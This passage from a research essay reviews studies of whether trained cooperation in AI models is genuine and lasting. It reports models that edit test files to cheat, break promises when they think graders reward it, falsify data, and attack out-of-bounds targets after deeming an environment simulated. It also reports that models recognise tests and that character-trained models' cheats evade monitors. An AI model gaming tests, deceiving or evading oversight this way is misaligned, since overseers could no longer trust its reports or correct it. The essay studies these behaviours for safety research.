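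The method also detected a change in two models that Redwood Research had trained by RL on coding tasks, where both learned to cheat by editing the files that tested their code. This training raised the average gap in favour of graders from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The smaller rise fits Redwood's separate impression that the training had affected Kimi less deeply. The documents never mentioned editing test files, so the models had apparently become more responsive to graders in general.

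### A promise that depends on the grader

Højmark and colleagues then studied o3 at several stages of an RL run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. They trained 36 copies of each of four checkpoints, which are versions saved during training, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the models sided with graders more strongly as RL went on. Conflicts that didn't involve graders, such as those between users and leadership, showed much less change. The gaps in those conflicts would probably have grown too if later checkpoints had merely become better at learning from documents. The rise in siding with graders was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

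In the test closest to cooperation, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, and could then complete its coding task only by using it. One copy of the model had read that graders reward finishing the task at all costs while the leadership demands honesty. The other had read the reverse. The table gives the share of runs in which each copy broke its promise.

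| Checkpoint | Graders reward completion, leadership wants honesty | Graders reward honesty, leadership wants completion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In log-odds, the gap is about 0.7 for the early checkpoint and 4.2 for the late one. A model that followed its developer's wishes would have broken more promises in the second column than in the first, while one that valued promises for their own sake would have kept them in both. The late checkpoint kept 91% of its promises when it believed that graders rewarded honesty, so it would have looked trustworthy in an ordinary honesty test under those conditions. The researchers found a similar pattern in a second test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator.

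The gap between the two copies is more informative than either percentage. Both copies of the early checkpoint broke far fewer promises than the same checkpoint had before reading any documents. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much text about honesty made honesty more salient, regardless of who was said to want it. This should affect both copies and mostly cancel out when they are compared, but the 9% may be lower than it would be if the model had learned about the grader in some other way. The late checkpoint's 87% was close to its original rate. Perhaps it had assumed all along that graders reward completion, though the salience of honesty and the belief about graders may also have offset each other.

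The evidence for an increase during RL comes from only one run of one model family, and most of the tasks were short. Getting the documents to work took a lot of trial and error, and models sometimes failed to use what they had read even when they could repeat it if asked. So a small gap can mean either that a model isn't a reward-seeker or that the documents had little effect. Fine-tuning might also change more than the intended belief, and future models might notice that someone had implanted it.

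### Contrastive beliefs about cooperation

The company could use the same method on cooperation. Suppose two teams share four meeting rooms, and the model plans the week for one of them. It can propose the plan that fits in the most meetings overall or the one that fits in the most for its own team. The company gives one copy of the model documents saying that graders reward joint gains while the company's managers want the model to win. It gives the other copy documents with the two goals swapped. Neither set mentions meeting rooms or describes an assistant dividing anything.

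Each copy then plans 500 weeks from a friendly chat about colleagues and another 500 from a bare table of points. Two copies of the parent model do the same. The results table shows invented rates at which the copies choose the joint plan, on the assumption that the parent responds the same way to both formats.

| | Graders reward joint gains | Graders reward winning | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Parent** | 45% | 37% | 8 points |
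| **Style only** | 46% | 38% | 8 points |
| **Context-bound habit, in the chat** | 84% | 80% | 4 points |
| **Context-bound habit, in the points table** | 44% | 37% | 7 points |
| **Strategic cooperation for reward** | 91% | 22% | 69 points |
| **Cooperative disposition** | 83% | 77% | 6 points |

If the parent became a reward-seeker during its own RL, a model that has learned only a style will also have a large gap, and the company shouldn't attribute that gap to its 10,000 conversations. A habit and a disposition both produce high rates and a small gap in the chat, so the company needs the points table to tell them apart.

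Only reward-seeking produces the 69-point gap. A model that cooperates because partners might retaliate is also strategic, but its beliefs about graders needn't affect whether it cooperates. To detect that motive, the company would need a different pair of documents. One could describe other firms' scheduling agents as keeping records of who has treated them fairly, and the other could describe them as keeping no records.

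A large negative gap, such as 30% in the first column and 85% in the second, would mean the model follows the managers. The company might be happy with that, but the cooperation would end if the managers changed their minds.

It's better to contrast the graders with managers than with users. Documents saying that users want to win at others' expense would resemble the ones Kumar and colleagues used to change how much models trusted people. The copy that read them might cooperate less because it distrusted its users, which would partly hide the effect of the graders' preference.

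A small gap is reassuring only if the test could have produced a large one. The company should first ask both copies what graders reward. It should then repeat the experiment on a model it has deliberately trained to please graders. If that model has a small gap too, the documents or the task need more work.

### When a model recognises a test

Reward-seeking is harder to detect when a model knows that someone is testing it. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) defines evaluation awareness as the ability to tell evaluation from deployment, a model's real work after release. It traces the first anecdotal report of this ability to Claude 3 Opus in 2024. While looking for a sentence in a long text, the model speculated that someone had inserted the sentence as a joke or to see whether it was paying attention.

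*EvalDetectBench* describes an earlier benchmark that used 1,000 transcripts to measure how well models can tell tests from real use. The best of nine models scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agentic tasks. The score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing would score 0.5.

An invented example shows how this could mislead the company. Suppose its model spares 95% of bookings when it recognises a test and 60% otherwise. If it recognises half the company's tests, it will spare 77.5% of bookings in testing. If it mistakes only 1% of real tasks for tests, it will spare about 60% in real use. Running ten times as many tests would make the 77.5% estimate more precise but no closer to 60%.

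Games are especially easy to recognise as tests, because few people ask an assistant to choose between two moves in a payoff table as part of their work. Recognising the test can bias the results either way. A model might cooperate because the tester seems to want cooperation, or defect because no real person loses anything.

Developers now regularly report evaluation awareness. In October 2025, Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* reported that in about 13% of transcripts from an automated assessment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had said it suspected it was being tested, especially in strange scenarios. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, a June 2026 report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic described the model's awareness of evaluation and reasoning about being graded as significant and not always put into words. Anthropic also reported that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced awareness of evaluation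 significantly more than earlier models.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has the most detailed figures on evaluation awareness. To simulate ordinary use, OpenAI had Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, continue 54,218 real coding tasks from its own staff. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of evaluation in 9.6% of them and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. Apollo Research found that Astra expressed this awareness much more often in scenarios designed to provoke deception and sabotage, in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest.

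In one of Apollo's scenarios, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo doesn't regard Astra's low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about its alignment, because Astra so often suspected it was being tested and the testing period was short.

OpenAI also checked whether awareness could explain Astra's better record in the simulated coding work. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol 73. After OpenAI left out tasks in which either model had voiced awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. The company could make the same comparison with spared bookings. But this would remove only the suspicions that a model writes down, and the remaining tasks might also offer less opportunity to misbehave.

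Metagaming is a broader term for such reasoning. OpenAI borrowed it from tabletop games, where players metagame by using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. In the Astra card, it means reasoning about how an answer will be graded, rewarded or monitored. OpenAI suggests treating evaluations where this happens much like ones the model saw during training. Noticing a test doesn't prove that a model would behave differently without one, just as a person who notices a security camera may not have intended to steal.

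Excusing bad behaviour because the model thought the situation wasn't real would also be a mistake. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Astra in simulated cybersecurity challenges, where the model sometimes attacked out-of-bounds targets. Astra often considered that the environment might be a simulation, and AISI doesn't yet know how much this influenced the model's actions. But AISI points to earlier incidents in which other developers' models wrongly described real systems as simulated before acting out of bounds. If the company's model deletes a booking after reasoning that the calendar is probably fake, it could do the same to a real calendar.

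Contrastive documents help because both copies face the same task with the same clues, so recognising a test can't by itself make one copy cooperate more than the other. Recognising a test could still widen the gap in cooperation between them, because a model that detects signs of a test may reason more about graders than it would during routine work, and so rely more on what it has read about them. The company should measure the gap on tasks that look like ordinary calendar work, as well as on obvious games.

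### Measuring what a model represents

Researchers can also look for a motive inside the model. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can compare the activations for two kinds of text, such as true and false statements, and find a direction in which the activations differ. They can then measure how far new activations lie along that direction, or shift the activations along it and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

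In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for such a direction in six open models by comparing activations on 16 pairs of short prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model that it was talking to a real user, and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. In every model, the resulting direction separated real chats from test prompts with a score above 0.7 at the best layer, on the same scale as before. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of evaluation awareness, and the prompts with the most test-like activations were hardly more likely to make the model mention a test.

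Steering Qwen3-8B and two Olmo models towards the evaluation side of the direction made all three talk more about being evaluated, so the direction can affect what a model writes. A high reading may not mean the model has recognised a test, because test questions also differ from real chats in subject and style. The steering results also don't show whether the models would cooperate more, only that they talk more about evaluation.

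Kumar and colleagues used a similar method to check whether their models believed what they had read about chatbot users. They found a truth direction in the original Qwen3-32B by comparing true and false statements on unrelated topics, namely cities and Spanish translations. They then applied it unchanged to the trained copies. In each copy's activations, the claims from its own documents fell further towards the true end than the claims from the other sets.

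Familiar wording might produce the same result, so the researchers also negated the claims. In all 12 copies they could test, negating a claim from the copy's own documents moved it towards the false end, while negating claims from the other sets moved them towards the true end. Familiarity can't easily explain this, because a negated claim uses nearly the same words. This is good evidence that the training changed what the models represented as true. But it doesn't explain how much money a copy sent in the trust game, since two copies can hold the same belief about users and act on it differently.

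### Testing whether a persona causes the behaviour

Other researchers have looked for directions that correspond to a model's character. In 2025, Chen and colleagues proposed persona vectors for monitoring and controlling character traits. In 2026, Lu and colleagues described the Assistant Axis, a direction that separates a model's usual assistant character from other roles. Kumar and colleagues cite this work and *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* by Wang and colleagues (2025) to support the idea that narrow training can change a model's behaviour broadly by shifting it to a different persona. If so, the company's conversations might work by moving its model towards the persona of a considerate colleague.

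Kumar and colleagues tested whether personas explained their own results. All their trained copies had drifted away from the usual assistant character, and the antisocial copies had drifted furthest. The researchers then limited the drift while the models made their choices. Let $h$ be the activations at one layer, $v$ a direction of length 1 pointing away from the assistant character, and $\tau$ the furthest that activations may lie along it. The intervention replaces $h$ with

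$$h - \max(0,\; h \cdot v - \tau)\,v$$

Activations beyond the limit move back to it, and the rest stay the same. If drift had caused the difference in trust, limiting the activations should have narrowed that difference. Instead, the difference in the amount sent grew from $1.77 to $2.26. The amount fell from $5.78 to $5.55 for prosocial copies and from $4.01 to $3.29 for antisocial copies.

The researchers also compared the difference between the prosocial and antisocial copies with directions for 275 roles and 240 traits. The prosocial end was closest to roles such as caregiver and altruist, and the antisocial end to roles such as saboteur and spy. The match was far stronger than with random directions. But steering models along a combined persona direction changed the amount sent by at most $0.09, compared with a natural difference of $1.66 between the two kinds of copy. When the researchers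 tried other layers and directions on the original model, the largest change was $0.42.

Emotion didn't explain the difference either. The researchers combined directions for anger, disgust, fear and sadness, subtracted the one for joy, and steered along the result. Pushes of up to four times the natural difference between the two kinds of copy changed the amount sent by at most $0.13. A push about 80 times as large reversed the order, so that antisocial copies sent more. But activations that extreme may never occur in normal use, so the reversal is weak evidence of why the copies originally differed.

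These results count against simple explanations in terms of persona or emotion, though a persona might still work through other layers or through something more complicated than a single direction. Even if the company's training moved the model's activations towards a "considerate colleague" direction, that alone wouldn't show that the change caused the model to spare any bookings.

### What a representation can show about a motive

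The evidence is stronger when changing a representation changes the relevant behaviour. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic's researchers found internal representations of graders in Claude Fable 5, including when the model didn't mention graders. Steering against that representation changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training, which suggests that the model had been using the representation to earn reward.

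The company could try suppressing its model's representation of graders in the calendar task. Suppose the model normally spares 90% of bookings, but only 50% under this suppression. If suppressing a random direction by the same amount leaves the rate at 89%, the model's good conduct probably depends on expecting a grade. If the rate stays near 90% under both interventions, the company has some evidence against reward-seeking, provided suppressing the grader representation changes the behaviour of a model known to please graders.

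A representation of the other team would be harder to interpret, because a model has to represent the team's plans both to avoid disrupting them and to exploit the team. Finding a direction that tracks how much the team would lose shows that the information is available to the model, but not whether the model treats the loss as a reason to stop.

Even strong evidence that a model seeks reward doesn't show why it does. It might seek a grader's approval for its own sake, or to protect some other aim, such as avoiding further modification. Højmark and colleagues' method doesn't distinguish between these motives, because both lead a model to do what it believes graders reward. The company could train two more copies on documents that give the same account of what graders reward, but tell one copy that scores affect what happens to a model and the other that they never do. If only the copy that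 believes scores have consequences cooperates, it probably seeks approval for the sake of those consequences.

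## Whether cooperation survives further training

The company will keep training its model after testing it, perhaps to handle spreadsheets better, then to schedule faster, then to close more sales. Any of this could weaken the cooperation trained earlier, and the company wouldn't notice unless it repeated its tests.

The risk that further training will erode cooperation depends on what the new data contain. Spreadsheet exercises are benign training because they have nothing to do with agreements or other people's bookings. A scheduling dataset might be mostly harmless but include some conflicting data, such as a few dozen conversations in which the assistant takes another team's room and the user is delighted. Sales training would be opposing training if it rewarded the model whenever it broke an agreement to win a customer. A model that still keeps agreements after a month of spreadsheet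 training has passed an easy test, because nothing in that training discouraged keeping them.

In 2023 and 2024, several research groups found that fine-tuning a chat model on a small number of harmful examples could undo much of its safety training. Even harmless data sometimes weakened it. However, Jagadeesh and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which misaligned behaviour persisted through safety training.

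How well a behaviour survives further training seems to depend on when the model learned it. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites a finding by Ji and colleagues that further fine-tuning quickly erases behaviour learned in earlier fine-tuning, while behaviour learned in pretraining lasts much better. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) calls models' tendency to revert to what they learned in pretraining "alignment elasticity". If this tendency is general, further training could easily erase what the model learned from the company's 10,000 conversations, because they came after the parent model's pretraining on web text.

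### Training on something else

The clearest test of benign training is in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026). They used two versions of Qwen3-32B that Li and colleagues had released. Both had learned, from about 10,000 answers written by Claude, to see things through a philosophy of impermanence, which was meant to reduce self-interested misconduct. One had also been trained beforehand on documents about the philosophy. De la Fuente and Conmy tested the models in fictional scenarios that tempt a model to commit murder or exfiltration (moving data out without permission). The original Qwen model misbehaved in roughly 40% to 46% of runs, and both trained versions did so far less often.

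The researchers then trained both versions on generic questions with answers in Qwen's own words. They call the resulting loss of the trained behaviour wash-out. If $m$ is the rate of misconduct, the share of the training's effect that has been lost is

$$\frac{m_{\text{now}} - m_{\text{trained}}}{m_{\text{parent}} - m_{\text{trained}}}$$

The share of the effect lost is 0 when the behaviour is intact and 1 when the model behaves like its parent again. At its worst point, the version trained only on answers had lost 88% of the effect, compared with 39% for the version also trained on documents.

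Each figure comes from a single training run, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The later training may also have been less neutral than it looks, because it used answers in Qwen's own words. Those answers are examples of how Qwen normally behaves, and they may have moved the model back towards that behaviour in a way that text about spreadsheets or chemistry would not.

A company could easily cause this kind of wash-out while trying to fix something else. Training on Claude's answers had damaged the model's reasoning, and its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, had fallen from about 70% to 46%. The later training raised the score again, but the good conduct faded, and a developer tracking only the science scores would have missed the loss.

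The order of training made a large difference. When de la Fuente and Conmy mixed 2,956 of Qwen's own generic answers into the philosophy data from the start, the model scored 69% on GPQA and misbehaved in 4% of runs. In an earlier experiment, when such answers came only after the philosophy training, the model scored 71% but misbehaved in 41% of runs. The exact gap isn't reliable because the two models came from separate experiments. If another model wrote the company's 10,000 conversations, the company should mix in ordinary replies from its own model during the cooperative training, not afterward.

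Training on an unrelated subject can also weaken safe behaviour. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes models that learned a set of values at different stages, some from the beginning of pretraining. The researchers then trained each model on 60,000 further examples from chemistry education. Every model's values weakened, but the models that had learned them from the beginning still showed them more strongly than the others. But learning the values early gave no clear protection against harmful requests. The success rate of these requests rose from about 2% before the chemistry training to between 20% and 60% afterwards, depending on the model.

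Replay, which means mixing old examples into new training data, was an easy remedy. When the researchers added 3,000 of the original safety examples to the chemistry data, the rate stayed at about 2% for every model. The company could do the same with a few hundred of its cooperative conversations whenever it trains the model on something new. The model would then behave well with regular replay, which may be all the company's customers need, but this wouldn't show much about how firmly the behaviour is fixed.

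Results for reinforcement learning differ. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* examined midtraining on documents about how AI systems behave. According to a summary by Baines and colleagues, the effects tended to disappear during later reasoning training, and more realistic tests of chat and tool use showed no clear improvement.

Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of training a small Claude model on documents about Claude's constitution and on high-quality conversations persisted throughout later RL. They compared four versions of the model. One had received only general chat and tool-use training before RL. The other three had first trained on the documents, and two of those had also trained on the conversations, one set about harmlessness and the other about the model's own values. The researchers also report that the document and conversation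 stages reinforced each other.

The direction of the later training probably explains much of this disagreement. Kutasov and colleagues chose RL tasks aimed at harmlessness, which rewarded much the same conduct as the documents described. Training in reasoning rewards correct answers, mostly regardless of the model's character. The company's sales training would resemble neither. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in tasks that encourage cheating.

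### A few examples that point the other way

Baines and colleagues studied conflicting data in their dispatch task, where a model assigns voyages to the crews of trading ships. Some copies of the model had read about the charter, a procedure for sharing out work fairly. Under the charter, a crew qualifies if it is skilled enough, has made fewer than three runs that week and has any speciality the voyage requires. The job goes to the qualified crew with the fewest runs that year, with further rules for ties. None of its rules involves cost, whereas a profit-seeking dispatcher picks the cheapest crew.

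In one training example, a voyage of difficulty 4 needs three sailors for five days. Only one of the five crews, Kest, has enough skill, and it is also the cheapest, at 405 coins compared with 510 for the next. The assistant gives Kest the job in a single line without explanation. As in all 8,192 original examples, the answer is right under either motive.

The researchers then replaced 164 of these examples, or 2%, with ones in which the charter and profit conflicted and the assistant chose profit. The table shows how often each copy of GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter on new cases where the two motives conflicted.

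| What the model had read | All examples neutral | 164 examples favour profit |
|---|---|---|
| Charter documents (190 million tokens) | 90% | 13% |
| Charter documents (1 billion tokens) | 89% | 17% |
| Unrelated text | 37% | 5% |

Training on roughly five times as much text about the charter raised the final figure by only four percentage points. The figure also fell in two smaller models, from 65% to 9% in one and from 75% to 5% in the other.

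Even so, the documents had some effect. The rate for the copy trained on unrelated text also fell, from 37% to 5%, so the charter copy remained ahead, though its lead shrank from 2.7 to 1.0 in log-odds. The reverse experiment had a milder result. Copies trained on documents about profit chose the profitable crew 92% of the time after neutral examples. After 164 examples favouring the charter, they chose it 46% of the time, still somewhat more often than they followed the charter (38%).

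The 164 conflicting examples could outweigh 190 million tokens because they were the only examples that distinguished between the two motives, and all of them favoured profit. The other 8,028 fit both motives equally well. After neutral training, the charter copy chose the cheapest crew in 7% of test cases and the profit copy did so in 92%, so each conflicting example is about 13 times as likely under the profit motive. An ideal reasoner who initially thought the charter motive a million times more likely would favour the profit motive after six such examples. Neural networks don't explicitly weigh hypotheses like this, but training does adjust them to reduce their errors on the examples.

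The company can't judge its scheduling data by the percentage of bad examples. If 98% of the conversations never involve a conflict between teams, what the model learns about such conflicts depends on the remaining 2%. Adding an equal number of good examples might not preserve what the model learned earlier. Baines and colleagues found that a mixture of 80% neutral examples, 10% favouring the charter and 10% favouring profit removed most of the benefit of the documents.

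The change hardly showed in conversation. The researchers compared the charter copy trained on neutral examples with the one whose examples included the 164. They quizzed both with 14 questions on each of seven charter rules and asked them to explain how they would choose a crew. They also asked about ordinary business decisions, such as whether to buy from a cheaper supplier or from one owed the next order under a fairness policy. The two copies knew the charter equally well and were about equally inclined to put rules before profit, yet when assigning crews, one followed the charter 90% of the time and the other 13%. After training its model on scheduling, the company could miss a change this large if it only asked the model how it would treat another team's booking.

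The damage did show when the researchers varied how much more the crew favoured by the charter cost than the cheapest crew. In the original tests, this premium averaged about 50%. After training on neutral examples, or on examples that always favoured the charter, the copies followed the charter about equally often at every premium. After training on the 164 conflicting examples, they followed it much less as the premium rose. If the company repeats only one test after each round of training, it should choose one in which cooperating carries a high premium, because a test with a low premium would understate the damage.

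As with any flat curve, the earlier one doesn't necessarily mean that the model valued fairness above money. The charter doesn't mention price, so the model may not have taken price into account until it was trained on the conflicting examples.

The method of later training mattered even when the examples were neutral. Baines and colleagues trained a Gemma model by RL on assignments that satisfied both motives. Without written reasoning, the copy trained on text about the charter followed it only 8 percentage points more often than a control copy, and both came to prefer profit. With written reasoning, the charter copy often used ideas from the charter to narrow its options, sometimes quoting it verbatim, but then chose the cheapest crew. The researchers don't yet know whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

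Later training that covers only some good habits may also weaken the others. In another experiment, researchers trained models on text about "Python 4", an invented programming language with eight unusual rules, and then on solutions that used four of them. As the second stage of training continued, the models followed the other four rules less and less. If the company's next dataset showed the assistant keeping agreements but never sharing credit, the assistant might stop crediting Priya.

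The experiment uses artificial worlds, and most of the results come from one training run per condition. Each voyage also has a definite right answer under each motive, which is seldom true of office work. But the experiment resembles the company's situation in an important respect, since ordinary business data contain many cases where fairness and profit agree and a few where profit is chosen over fairness.

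### Training that rewards the opposite

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) tests what happens when later training works directly against a model's character. The researchers first used synthetic documents, SFT and RL to teach gpt-oss-20b a constitution with five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, prefer certain cheeses and favour America. They then rewarded the model for answering harmful requests that another model had rewritten as maths problems, while still penalising it for answering the same requests in plain language. They applied the same rewards and penalties to the original gpt-oss-20b.

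| | Before | After 60 steps | After 120 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original model** | 8% | 82% | 92% |
| **Character-trained models** | at most 1.4% | 60% | 85–91% |

The figures are shares of new maths-style requests that received a seriously harmful answer. Character training slowed the learning of misconduct but didn't stop it.

Even the delay doesn't seem to have come from the rule against harm. The researchers trained another model on a constitution without that rule, and it gave harmful answers to 59% of the requests after 60 steps, about the same as the models that had the rule. Any character training of this kind apparently made the model somewhat slower to change. Without this control, one would naturally have credited the rule, and the company could make the same mistake if its model lost its cooperation more slowly than the parent model did.

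Character training gave more protection when the researchers kept rewarding the models for following the constitution on some of the other prompts. After 60 steps, the character-trained models answered 16% to 32% of the maths-style requests harmfully, compared with 67% for the original model. But by step 120 they averaged 65%. The mixed reward seems to have delayed the rise in harmful answers, though most of these figures come from single training runs.

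The character-trained models were also more likely to argue that their rules didn't apply before giving a harmful answer. By the end, they did this for 92% of their harmful answers, compared with 34% for the original model. One model reasoned that a shiv was "just a small weapon", and another that a crime involving stolen credit cards was non-violent. This is called motivated reasoning, because the model seems to argue towards a conclusion it is already inclined to reach. After sales training, a cooperative model might similarly reason that an agreement about rooms covers only client meetings, so it doesn't apply to an internal one.

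The models had not forgotten their rules. In about 86% of their harmful answers, the reasoning called the request harmful or asked whether to answer it, compared with about 24% for the original model. This could be a sign of conscience, but part of the earlier SFT had trained the models on reasoning that considered the constitution before answering. They may have kept this way of reasoning after the RL changed the conclusion, much as a model can keep a cooperative tone after it stops cooperating. Reminders of the constitution lowered the rate of harmful answers slightly in nearly every case but left most of the new behaviour in place. If the models had merely overlooked the rules, reminders would probably have helped more.

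Whatever causes motivated reasoning, it could be useful to developers, because a monitor can look for a model arguing its way out of its own rules and alert them during training. But most of the promise-breaking models that Shi and colleagues studied never mentioned the promise, so there was no such argument to detect.

In a second, less encouraging experiment, Khursheed and colleagues trained models on coding tasks that rewarded cheating on the tests. On one set of new tasks that a model could pass only by cheating, the original model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%, and the character-trained models learned to cheat as well. On a harder set, monitors caught fewer of the character-trained models' cheats than of the original model's, apparently because the character-trained models cheated on tasks where cheating is harder to spot.

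The researchers tried to prevent this by including questions about the constitution in about a quarter of the training and rewarding good answers. Some of the questions were about gaming a metric, yet the models cheated just as much. They were learning to talk honestly about evaluations while learning to cheat on them with tools. The company's replayed conversations might likewise keep the model considerate in chat but not when it edits someone's calendar, so the replay should also include calendar-editing tasks.

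### What survives elsewhere

Training that opposed the models' character mostly changed the behavior it rewarded. After the same RL, the character-trained models still cheated about half as often as the original model on single-turn text tasks unlike the coding exercises. After the training on harmful requests, the original model lied more under pressure, while the character-trained models barely did. But that training made every model take harmful actions more often in scenarios like Anthropic's honeypots.

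Jagadeesh and colleagues found a similar pattern in the model that OpenAI trained by RL on beneficial traits. They fine-tuned it to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice and measured how far its scores fell on five evaluations, each with a scale from 0 to 1.

| Evaluation | Drop in the comparison model | Drop in the trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
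| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's Model Spec | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The trait-trained model did only slightly better than the comparison model on the two health evaluations, which the harmful training targeted. It kept most of its good behaviour on the other three, which had nothing to do with medicine, while the comparison model got much worse.

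However, we can't credit this to the beneficial traits, because the comparison model had not been through the RL stage at all. (Khursheed and colleagues describe it as having received the same amount of computing, but that was true only of the comparison model in Jagadeesh and colleagues' other experiments.) As Jagadeesh and colleagues point out, a long course of RL on mathematics and code might have made the model just as hard to change. Repeating the harmful fine-tuning on a model that had received the same amount of ordinary RL would show whether the beneficial traits made the difference.

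If the pattern holds for cooperation, sales training that rewards broken agreements would quickly teach the company's model to break agreements with customers. The model might keep cooperating longer when it handles calendars or deals with colleagues. That would limit the damage but also make it harder to find, because the model would still pass most of the company's old tests.

### Whether reasons make good conduct last

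Kutasov and colleagues found that their models behaved much better after training on replies that explained why the assistant resisted temptation. One might expect a model that understands its rules to keep following them longer through further training.

Khursheed and colleagues tested this by writing three versions of their constitution. One stated the rules without giving a reason, another said they applied because the constitution assigned them, and a third derived them from loyalty to America. The models learned these justifications, and two cited theirs when asked about their preferences. Yet after the opposing training, all three were about equally harmful and argued their way around the rules about equally often.

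The two results are compatible because Kutasov and colleagues measured whether good conduct spread to new situations, while Khursheed and colleagues measured whether it survived rewards for the opposite. Understanding why agreements matter could help a model recognise one in an unfamiliar calendar, but it doesn't reduce the reward for breaking the agreement during sales training. RL strengthens whatever behaviour earns the reward, and a model with good reasons for keeping an agreement can learn to justify ignoring them.

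The reasons also differed in kind. Kutasov and colleagues' assistant applied its principles to each case, while in Khursheed and colleagues' third constitution, the reason for avoiding harm was that America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American systems. That is a remote reason for refusing to help someone with a weapon, and a more relevant one might have held up better. Khursheed and colleagues also did only one character-training run per constitution, on one small model, so they could have missed a modest benefit. Li and colleagues had found that explaining the values behind rules made models less likely to reinterpret the rules, but they didn't then train the models to break them.

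It isn't certain that reasons work through their meaning. De la Fuente and Conmy taught a small Qwen model to put its final answers to maths questions in a box, then asked it questions on other subjects. After training on examples alone, it boxed 10% of those answers. When each training reply began with a sentence stating that the model always boxes its final answer, it boxed about 94%. But it still boxed 62.5% when the sentence said only that this was one question from a larger set, and the researchers can't explain why. A stated policy about boxes barely counts as a reason, so the result doesn't undermine Kutasov and colleagues' findings. It does suggest comparing reasons with irrelevant text of the same length before concluding that the model understands the reasons.

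### What lasting behaviour proves

In one of Khursheed and colleagues' constitutions, the model likes certain cheeses, such as Colby over Stilton, only because a list specifies them, which is about as shallow as a trained preference can be. That preference mostly survived both kinds of opposing training, while the refusal to help with harmful maths-style requests did not. But neither kind of training involved cheese, so the preference was never trained against. The preference for America often eroded even though it wasn't trained against either, so later training can also damage things it doesn't target, in ways that are hard to predict.

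A behaviour that lasts through later training is weak evidence of a disposition unless that training put pressure on it. The company's model might keep crediting Priya through a year of spreadsheet training out of a habit as shallow as the taste for Colby. Losing the behaviour is also weak evidence that the disposition was never there, since sales training can remove a real one.

A more informative measure is how much opposing data it takes to undo the behaviour, compared with how much it takes to undo an unimportant habit that the model learned in the same way. Suppose the company also trains its model to choose the room on the lower floor when two rooms are equally suitable. It uses the same number of conversations, and continues until the model does this as reliably as it spares other teams' bookings. The company then trains one copy of the model on examples in which the assistant deletes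 bookings, and another on examples in which it chooses the upper floor. After each batch, it tests both copies on new calendar tasks. The figures here are invented, and the parent model's rate is 40% for both behaviours.

| Opposing examples | Spares the booking | Chooses the lower floor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 20 | 88% | 79% |
| 40 | 85% | 65% |
| 80 | 79% | 50% |
| 160 | 65% | 42% |
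| 320 | 48% | 40% |

Each behaviour has lost half of its training effect when the rate reaches 65%, midway between 90% and the parent's 40%. If $N$ is the number of opposing examples needed to reach that point, the persistence ratio is

$$\frac{N_{\text{cooperation}}}{N_{\text{control}}} = \frac{160}{40} = 4$$

A ratio near 1 would mean that cooperation is no more firmly fixed than a preference for the lower floor. A ratio of 4 means that something makes cooperation harder to remove, but the cause may not be the company's training. The parent may already have been generally reluctant to delete other people's things, which the opposing examples must also overcome. To check this, the company could train the parent on the same deletion examples and see how quickly its own 40% falls. It could also repeat the experiment with a copy trained on the same conversations with everything cooperative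 removed, as Khursheed and colleagues did with their rule against harm. If that copy is just as hard to push towards deleting bookings, the cooperative content didn't cause the resistance.

The comparison is fair only if the opposing examples are equally clear in both cases and everything else about the later training is the same. Technical choices can greatly affect the result. In de la Fuente and Conmy's experiments, a behaviour faded faster when they continued training the same small set of added weights than when they started a new set or updated the whole model. Testing conditions can matter too. In one of their comparisons, an apparent difference of 8 percentage points between two models shrank to 0.2 when they tested both in the same session.

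The company could also measure how easily the behaviour comes back. After sales training has reduced the model's cooperation to its parent's level, the company could train both on the original conversations, a few at a time. If the model recovers after 50 conversations and the parent needs 2,000 to reach the same level, the sales training had suppressed much of what the model learned without removing it. The company should then test the recovered model on choices where the user gives up a lot by cooperating, as well as choices where the user gives up little, because a model that quickly recovers in familiar chats may still fail to cooperate when the user would lose a room.

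## How to design a study that can tell the difference

Suppose the company now wants to run these tests as one study to tell its customers whether training on 10,000 cooperative conversations makes a model cooperative. Comparing one trained model with its parent wouldn't settle this, because the company might have trained an unusually good copy by chance.

### The training arms

The study has four arms, each a group of models that get the same treatment. Models in the first arm train on the cooperative conversations. Those in the second train on neutral conversations of the same length and tone, in which nobody's interests conflict. Those in the third train on conversations in which the assistant is just as polite but competes on the user's behalf. The fourth arm is the parent model with no extra training.

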